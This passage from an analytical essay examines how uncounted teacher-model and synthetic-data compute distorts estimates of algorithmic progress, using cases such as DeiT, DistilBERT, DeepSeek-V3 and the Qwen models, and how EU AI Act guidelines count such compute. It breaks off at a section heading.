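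The equation has no term for a teacher, however, and the rules for choosing models don't exclude distilled ones. DeiT gives an idea of the possible error. Its teacher raised the score from 81.8% to 83.4% without adding any images. For a model from 2020, the equation treats that rise as equivalent to about ten times more compute, or a little over two years of algorithmic progress. Adding the teacher to DeiT's total would raise its compute only 2.6-fold, which accounts for about 40% of the effect. The remainder could fairly count as a better method. (The effect looks so large partly because the equation caps the accuracy of models trained only on ImageNet at about 87% in that year.)

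Distilled models became common late in the period, so including them would make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. But the estimate would fall outside the wide range of 4 to 25 months only if many of the later scores depended on teacher models.

The problem is worse at high accuracy targets. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a simple fixed-score comparison, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 20 days. They explain that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach today's best scores. Models such as ViT-H/14 and Noisy Student also used JFT images to pass 88%, so a comparison at that level measures access to data as well as better methods.

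Erdil and Besiroglu also conclude that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models make better use of compute rather than data. Epoch AI puts compute's share of the progress at more than 75%. This split is less certain than the overall rate of progress. The estimated growth in effective data is 38% a year, but the interval runs from -47% to 134%. Teacher models make the split harder to interpret, because their labels let a student learn more from the same images, while that gain can appear in the equation as better use of compute.

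## How much does leaving out upstream compute inflate measured progress in language models?

Leaving out upstream compute makes progress look faster than it was only if newer models depend on it more than older ones did.

Let m be a model's total compute, including upstream compute, divided by its final-run compute. A model that relied on no other models has an m of 1. When a new model matches an old one's score:

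measured reduction = true reduction × m(new) ÷ m(old)

The measured reduction compares only the final runs, while the true reduction compares the totals. If both models have the same m, such as 10, leaving out upstream compute doesn't change the measured reduction. The comparison overstates progress if m has risen and understates it if m has fallen, as it did when ViT-H/14 overtook Noisy Student.

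Suppose an old model took 10²⁴ FLOP with nothing upstream. A new model reaches the same score with a final run of 10²³ FLOP, but it learned from a teacher that took 9 × 10²³ to train. Leaving aside the compute for running the teacher, the reduction depends on the counting rule:

| How the teacher counts | New model's total (FLOP) | m(new) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10²³ | 1 | 10× |
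| Shared among ten students | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 | 5.3× |
| Counted in full | 10²⁴ | 10 | None |

Researchers usually report progress as an annual rate, so the time between the two models matters as well. The same rise in m does little harm over a decade and a lot over a few months. If the measured rate is 16× a year, the true rates would be:

| Time between the models | If m doubled | If m rose tenfold |
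|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 14.8× | 12.4× |
| 2 years | 11.3× | 5.1× |
| 1 year | 8× | 1.6× |
| 8 months | 5.7× | 0.5× |

A rate below 1 means that total compute went up.

The models in earlier sections have very different values of m. DistilBERT's is between 4 and 7 if BERT's training counts in full. For the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model, m is about 3 if a quarter of the corpus is included, and more than 3,000 if the training of Qwen3-8B is included. These are single cases, but the formula uses the change in m over time, which is much harder to estimate.

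### Why the cheapest model at each score is often a distilled one

A fixed-score comparison that draws lines through record-holders uses the models with the lowest final-run compute, which are more likely than typical models to have a high m.

Ten hypothetical developers reach the same score in the same month, each using 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Nine put all of it into the final run. The tenth puts 90% into a teacher and trains a student with the rest. The average m of the ten models is 1.9, but the line goes through the student, whose m is 10.

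The other end of the line tends to have a low m. The first model to reach a score had no equally capable model to learn from, although it may have used weaker ones. Both ends therefore push the measured rate up. (The first model in the data isn't always the first in the world, because many leading developers don't publish enough to estimate their compute. Some lines therefore start late, with a model that may itself have had a teacher.)

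Picking the lowest compute figure also tends to select figures that are too low by mistake. Aaron Scher, who made MIRI's estimate of 16× to 60× a year, got rates of around 200× in early versions because a few models with wrong compute figures were setting the trend. The rate fell after Scher corrected them. A model trained with a large teacher whose compute isn't counted affects the trend in the same way, though the figure for the model's final training run can be accurate.

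### The main estimates

The most widely cited estimate for language models is about 3× a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, then fitted an equation in which a model's loss depends on its parameters (N), its training tokens (D) and the year:

loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−p × years) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−q × years)

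The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress by treating each passing year as equivalent to giving the model more parameters and more data. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023. This estimate is very uncertain, since different versions of the equation gave halving times from under two months to almost two years.

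The 2024 study covers only pretraining and doesn't count upstream compute. Its equation also can't separate better data from better use of data, so gains from a teacher model or cleaner text would count as algorithmic progress. But upstream compute probably didn't distort the estimate much. For most of the period studied, developers didn't commonly train language models on other models' output. The study also measures loss on ordinary English text, and in the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, model-written data hardly changed the error on such text. Even if m had risen tenfold over those nine years, the estimated rate of progress would fall only from 2.8× to 2.2× a year.

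*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then relates that score to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The parameter k is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b measures how good the recipe is. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

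Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also tried fitting k to all the models at once, which gave 2.7× to 3.5×, a range they expect is too low, and a simple regression, which gave 20×.

They also fitted lines through record-holding models, as MIRI did, and found rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trust this method less, partly because short gaps between releases can produce extreme annual rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million×, over a year.

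MIRI's estimate has the same weakness. It uses an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks, with a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median line falls by 16× a year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60×, but the individual lines range from 2× to 30,000×. Scher's best guess is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

Some critics suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the fast rates. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

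The line for a score of 40 shows how much upstream compute could matter over a short period. It runs from January to September 2025 and falls at 16.5× a year, so final-run compute dropped about sixfold in under eight months. If the last model's m was three times the first one's, total compute only halved, and the annual rate would be about 3×.

None of these estimates counts upstream compute, but they differ in which models they include:

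| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | No separate treatment |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 6× | 1× to 50× | Left out |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, appendix | 5× | 2× to 40× | Included |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | Included |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. The first is an updated interval from a later Epoch AI essay, the middle two span the results for different model families, and the last is Scher's personal judgement.

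### A check with two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, did better on the benchmarks with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less.

Both models may have relied heavily on other models. Alibaba also trained a larger Qwen3 model with 22 billion active parameters. If that model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-0.6B was, its training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it was also the new model's teacher, counting its training compute in full brings the new model's total to 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reduces the saving from 11-fold to 1.6-fold.

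But the older model also had upstream compute. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, wrote some of the older model's data, and adding that compute raises the saving to 2.1-fold. Counting upstream compute only for the newer model would make progress look too slow.

Neither total is complete, since earlier models may have generated some of Qwen3's data too. If the compute used to train the larger Qwen3 model were divided among ten models, the saving would be almost sevenfold, before adding anything to the older model's total.

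### Does leaving out distilled models change the result?

*Rosetta Stone* estimates a rate of progress of about 6× without distilled models and 5× with them. If uncounted teacher compute inflates measured progress, leaving out distilled models should lower the estimate, but here it seems to raise it.

This is a weak test, and the gap between 5× and 6× is too small to be meaningful. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back, they also added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, to their estimate of k, so two things changed at once. The uncertainty is also far larger than the gap. With the distilled models included, the 95% interval for the annual rise in b runs from 0.0 to 0.5, or from no progress to about 20× a year. The published inputs don't quite reproduce the 5× either, since the formula gives 6.3× with k at 0.1625 and b rising by 0.3 a year.

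The results for each Llama family are a little more informative, because adding the distilled models doesn't change which models determine k:

| Family used to estimate k | Most capable models: without → with distilled | Best recipes: without → with distilled |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama | 5× → 5× | 8× → 9× |
| Llama 2 | 4× → 3× | 4× → 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× → 20× | 30× → 30× |

The middle column follows the most capable models at each date. Distilled models are often smaller, weaker versions of those models, so it isn't surprising that adding them changes little. The last column follows the models with the highest b, meaning the most capability for their compute. Distilled models should do especially well on that measure, yet adding them hardly changes the rates there either.

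That is some evidence against a large effect. However, public information often doesn't show which models are distilled, and Ho and colleagues think many recent models were trained on synthetic data. If the models they kept also had a high m, leaving out the known distilled ones wouldn't remove the inflation.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Researchers also disagree about what causes the measured gains, and upstream compute is part of that argument. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author on both studies above, gave a best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. But Ho found this rate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

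Ho's explanation rests partly on better data, especially synthetic data and distillation. Gains from these two look larger because researchers usually leave out the bigger model's compute. Ho cites DistilBERT as an example of a dramatic gain, but the saving was probably three- to sixfold, not thirty- to fortyfold, even without counting the teacher's compute.

Ho wasn't sure that data could explain all of the measured progress, because studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. The other part of the explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

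#### Gains that grow with scale

To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. At small scale, the improvements they tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000.

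One change became more valuable with scale. This was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower level that took more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate three main savings:

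- 352× from replacing LSTMs with an early form of Transformer;
- 3.7× from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens, known as Chinchilla scaling;
- 2.6× from improvements that save about the same share of compute at any scale.

Together, these changes to network design and training account for a saving of about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. None of this saving requires a teacher or model-written data, so if the extrapolation is right, uncounted upstream compute can't be the main reason for the 2024 study's high estimate. About 6.5× remains unexplained, which Gundlach and colleagues say could come from data selection, improvements they didn't test, or errors in their extrapolation. Even if better data explained all of it, data would have contributed only about 1.2× a year.

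They extrapolated a long way, though, from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and they may not have found the best settings for large LSTMs. They also didn't test different datasets. They cite other research in which one newer dataset, DCLM, gave a tenfold saving, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

Gains that grow with scale also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large but otherwise identical mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

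This explanation works less well for MIRI's faster rates. Those lines compare models from 2023 to 2025, long after developers had switched to Transformers. The later models on each line also have smaller training runs than the earlier ones, so improvements that help most at large scale should help them less. More likely explanations are better data, learning from other models, training aimed at the benchmarks, and letting models reason for longer before they answer.

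#### How much comes from data?

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that ordinary algorithmic improvements have been fairly slow. He estimates that these improvements, excluding the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, total under 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes puts human-written expert data, synthetic data and distillation in a separate category, and describes his analysis as a quick one by a non-expert.

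Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one way to divide the saving:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5× |
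| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so they are more an illustration than a measurement. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40×.

The largest item, data, is also the one with upstream compute. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so people had done the selecting. Nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, whose quality scores originally came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its final run took three hours on eight H100 chips, or about 3 to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The earlier example of filtering a trillion tokens this way came to 3.4 × 10²⁰, about ten times as much. If nanochat had to cover all of that, the 40-fold saving would shrink to about fourfold. If a hundred models shared it, the saving would still be about 36-fold. (Neither figure includes training Llama.)

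A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that open models show large gains without help from other models. The commenter compared three families on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with about a tenth of the compute, and the commenter said none of the three used distillation, synthetic data or data aimed at the benchmark.

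The example shows that a tenfold difference in compute isn't proof of a hidden teacher. It is weaker evidence about progress over time, because Gopher is from 2021 and the two less efficient families are from 2023. Byrnes also notes that data could still explain the difference. Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books as the collection used for the other two, and far more news. People wrote that text, so it would have helped Gopher without adding to its upstream compute.

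The same commenter listed many newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. Gundlach answered that most of them came after 2023, when their study ends.

Gundlach later estimated algorithmic progress from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The contest fixes the dataset and the approximate size of the model, so better data can't contribute to the gains. By this estimate, algorithms improved by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues' earlier experiments imply almost the same rate for models of that scale.

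Including changes in data raises the total to around 300×, or a little over 2× a year. But Gundlach thinks much of the extra tenfold gain comes from how developers use data, such as choosing a suitable amount and not repeating it too often. By that estimate, better data alone contributed perhaps two- to fourfold over the whole period. Only part of that could come from models that write or filter text, so leaving out upstream compute is unlikely to inflate measured progress much on simple tests with small models. Gundlach finds a large role for data more plausible on specialised benchmarks, such as hard mathematics.

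#### Is distillation a one-time gain?

Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation can't keep raising the rate of progress. When developers first adopt it, small models suddenly improve. After that, each new small model has a teacher just as the previous one did, so the small models improve only as fast as the large ones.

The commenter expects m in the formula to rise once and then level off. Estimates of progress that span the rise would be too high, and those that cover only the period after it would be about right.

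Byrnes replied that the teachers keep improving. With a better teacher, a developer can reach the same score with a smaller student. Suppose a stronger teacher lets a student with 40 billion parameters match an earlier one with 100 billion. If both students train on the same number of tokens, final-run compute falls by 2.5×. If the stronger teacher also took four times as much compute to train, the ratio of teacher compute to student compute rises tenfold.

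Byrnes's reasoning about the cost of running models also applies to training them. So whether m keeps rising depends on whether the gap between teachers and students keeps growing. If teachers improve through better algorithms without using more compute, m rises more slowly.

### Did the forecast for September 2026 come true?

Scher also used the MIRI estimate to make a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year, some developer would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much. The 80% range was 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

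One critic considered the method unreliable but made a similar forecast of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. The disagreement was more about how to interpret the trend than about what would happen to final-run compute.

The forecast's date has passed, but it is unclear whether the forecast came true. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page ranks the model 100th of 242 on Epoch's own capability index, down from 10th of 142 at its release. About 90 more models now rank above it, so it is plausible that one of them needed far less compute, but the ranking doesn't measure compute. Checking the forecast requires a model with a reliable compute estimate and a score comparable with the 2025 index, and Scher expected the mix of tests in the index to change.

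A successful forecast would also be weak evidence for a rate near 20×, because anything from a twofold to a 200-fold reduction falls within the range. The forecast could come true through distillation alone. If a developer trained a model on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's outputs with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and matched its score, the forecast would be right. But counting the teacher's training in full would bring the new model's total to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the teacher's own.

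### Anthropic's account of its own models

Outside researchers have to estimate the compute behind most leading models, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has access to the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

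Errors in those estimates affect measured progress in the same way as m. Outsiders understate recent progress if they overestimate the compute of the newest models, and overstate it if they overestimate the compute of the older model at the start of a line. Errors of the same proportion at both ends cancel out.

Kaplan's account is strong evidence that capabilities can rise quickly without a matching rise in training compute. Distillation is also a less obvious explanation for such gains at the frontier. Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that it doesn't let a developer use the largest available budget to go beyond existing models.

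Upstream compute could still contribute to measured progress, through data that earlier models wrote or filtered and through tests of many ideas before the final run. If Kaplan's figures cover only each model's own training, some of the apparent algorithmic progress could come from compute used elsewhere in the company. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the rest of the account because a company can need more compute for research even when its final training runs grow slowly.

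## Can outsiders tell how much a cheap model owes to a stronger one?

The full compute behind a distilled model depends on how much of its training data came from a teacher model, which the student's developer knows, and how much compute the teacher took, which the teacher's developer knows. These developers are often different companies. Outsiders usually know neither figure, and often can't tell whether there was a teacher at all.

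Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress, but had trouble telling which models those were. They think OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, one of the strongest models in their data, from GPT-4.5. They also didn't know how much synthetic data recent models had used, or how much should disqualify a model.

### DeepSeek-V3's training cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is probably the best-known example of a cheap model. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse despite taking 11 times as many hours (30.84 million) on better chips (H100s).

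Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's figure, which some people doubted, is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reports for pretraining, the chips had to average about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. If Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much as V3.

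DeepSeek says its total excludes earlier research and experiments, which could be large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. But the Llama figure also covers only training, so the exclusion doesn't obviously favour either model.

The total probably also excludes most of the computing done by DeepSeek's own teacher models. For V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples, an internal version of R1 generated reasoning data, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, answered simpler questions. DeepSeek also trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and code to produce examples. Yet it counts only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, the same number it took just to create the fine-tuning data for the published R1.

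If the internal R1 took as long to train as the published one, counting it would add about 5% to V3's total. V2.5 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so if it trained on no more text than V3, counting it in full would add at most 57%. With both included, V3's total would still be about a seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute.

The scores also suggest that R1 isn't the main reason V3 needed far less compute than Llama. DeepSeek credits distillation from R1 for much of V3's strength in mathematics, where V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500 and Llama scored 73.8%. But V3 also matched Llama on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 88.5% to Llama's 88.6%, and R1's reasoning examples probably did little to help there.

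### Did DeepSeek use other companies' models?

DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. It did notice that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's referees that R1 hadn't copied reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check either statement.

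These statements cover V3's pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, but not whatever V2.5 learned before it generated data for V3. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it also licenses datasets from outside suppliers. Some of those datasets could contain model-written text, and DeepSeek might not know how much.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went much further in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and five other developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

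The advisory is weak evidence about the $5.6 million figure, which refers to the original V3. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but several of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out in 2025, too late to have helped train the original V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions.

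### The 2026 dispute

Neither the Chinese nor the US government denies that Chinese developers use distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes with Chinese models as teachers. The US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to breaches of the American companies' terms.

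Some cases are publicly documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

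These records show that distillation happens, but not how much of a model's ability comes from it. An anonymous US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, also anonymous, said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

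It isn't clear that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with the American frontier. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed it by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch guessed that the gap hadn't changed much.

#### How much could distillation save?

The same essay estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. For the R1-distilled Qwen models, the apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on a graduate-level science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so a single benchmark can be very misleading. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models across several benchmarks with a sixth as many tokens, but other changes also contributed, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

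If distillation had saved DeepSeek threefold, a further saving of nearly fourfold would still be needed to explain the 11-fold difference from Llama. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points to V3's mixture-of-experts design, a more efficient form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. (The last of these saves chip-hours but not operations.)

Nathan Lambert, who works on Olmo, is more sceptical. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs, and counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that Moonshot AI and MiniMax together received 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but Lambert doesn't consider it crucial. The best models now need large amounts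 of reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that distillation mainly supplies examples for early fine-tuning, which is followed by a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. He also says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

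Lambert also expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect, but the number alone doesn't establish that. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, together they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and the s1 team got a large gain in mathematics from 4.7 million. Small datasets can therefore matter for particular abilities, but DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and nobody outside the company knows what it did with the rest.

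Lambert has a stake in the argument too, since Olmo 3 learned from other models' outputs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit an ordinary research technique along with the abuse of model access.

#### Clues in the outputs

Researchers can also check whether a student model's writing resembles its teacher's. One method finds words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then groups models that overuse similar ones into a kind of family tree. Epoch AI notes that the results could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but isn't sure how much weight to give them. Some people have suggested on similar grounds that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

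Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. But a model can also pick up another model's phrases from web pages, as DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data suggests. Outsiders also can't tell from a resemblance how many tokens the developer used, or how much compute it took to generate them.

### Putting a limit on the missing compute

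Outsiders can still estimate how much the missing information could change the total. The compute for generating the teacher's text is:

teacher inference ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × teacher tokens

Dividing this by the compute for training the teacher cancels out the teacher's size, which developers often keep secret:

teacher inference ÷ teacher training ≈ teacher tokens ÷ (3 × tokens the teacher trained on)

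If a teacher model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, generating 4 billion tokens takes about 0.01% of its training compute, and generating 400 billion, the top of Lambert's range, takes 0.9%. The US agencies' "billions of tokens" could mean anything up to a trillion, but even a trillion from one teacher would take only about 2%.

Lambert says that developers often use many tokens of model output to refine a small amount of training data, so anyone judging by the size of the final dataset can seriously underestimate how many tokens the teacher model generated.

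The share is much larger when a teacher processes a student's entire pretraining data. Epoch AI gives the example of some Llama 4 models, which Meta trained alongside a larger model on equally large amounts of data. If the student trains on as many tokens as the teacher did, running the teacher on them takes a third as much compute as training it. It would be hard to run another company's model on that much data. Generating training data can also take more compute than the final training run of a very small student, as it did for the SYNTH model.

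For a student as large as DeepSeek-V3, the number of teacher tokens matters much less than the counting rule. There is no public evidence that the original V3 learned from an OpenAI model on a large scale, but suppose it did. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If V3's teacher took that much compute and trained on 15 trillion tokens, V3's total would be:

| Teacher tokens | Final run plus generation (FLOP) | Plus a twentieth of the teacher's training | Plus all of the teacher's training |
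|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

Using a hundred times as many teacher tokens raises V3's total compute by at most 11%, while counting all of the teacher's training raises it about 12- to 13-fold. If only the compute for generating the teacher's tokens is added, Llama 3.1 405B still takes at least ten times as much compute as V3. Adding a twentieth of the teacher's training reduces that to between six and seven times. Adding all of it puts V3's total above Llama's, even without counting anything upstream of Llama.

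Much the same is true of the dollar figure. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million. Even the larger amount would raise DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure by less than a fifth. That figure would greatly underestimate the cost of everything V3 depended on, mostly because it leaves out research and the training of any teacher model. Any tokens DeepSeek paid for would account for much less of the gap.

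A full count also depends on whether the developer used a teacher at all, which is hard to answer sensibly because a single answer from the teacher adds all of its training to the count, just as 400 billion tokens would. DeepSeek has said that V3's pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, so a strict full count would include those models' training even if every accusation against DeepSeek were false.

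## Where do existing rules and databases draw the line?

Lawmakers, contest organisers and database editors have to decide which upstream compute to count before they can say whether a law applies to a model, whether the model can enter a contest, or what compute figure to record for it. They draw the line in different places, but none of the rules below adds the compute for training a separate teacher to its student's total.

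### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines added a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above that threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text, and its developer has lighter duties, such as documentation. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

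The Commission counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, developers count only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the higher one, they count "cumulative" compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data and to train any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges. It excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, train a teacher model, or train helpers such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can also leave out evaluations, and research that improves the model only through what people learned from it. The Commission doesn't mention the compute used to run a teacher to get its probabilities, but the general rule seems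 to include it, because the exception covers only the teacher's training.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. It gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training. Neither exception appeared in the draft its AI Office had published three months earlier, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The draft proposed accepting reasonable estimates from developers who buy synthetic data, since they may not know how much output the seller discarded.

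Under the final guidelines, an earlier model's training counts if the new model inherits its weights, but not if the new model only learns from its outputs. DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, but Sanh and colleagues also copied half of BERT's layers into it. BERT's training would therefore count toward DistilBERT's total, but only because of the copied layers.

The teacher exception could determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's final run used about a third of the threshold compute, but counting the hypothetical o1-sized teacher from the previous section would bring V3's total to more than four times the threshold.

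The exception for public data also gives developers a way to lower their totals. Suppose a final run takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the synthetic data takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the total falls to 8 × 10²⁴, although the model is the same. But publishing would help competitors, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

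#### Who is responsible for a modified model?

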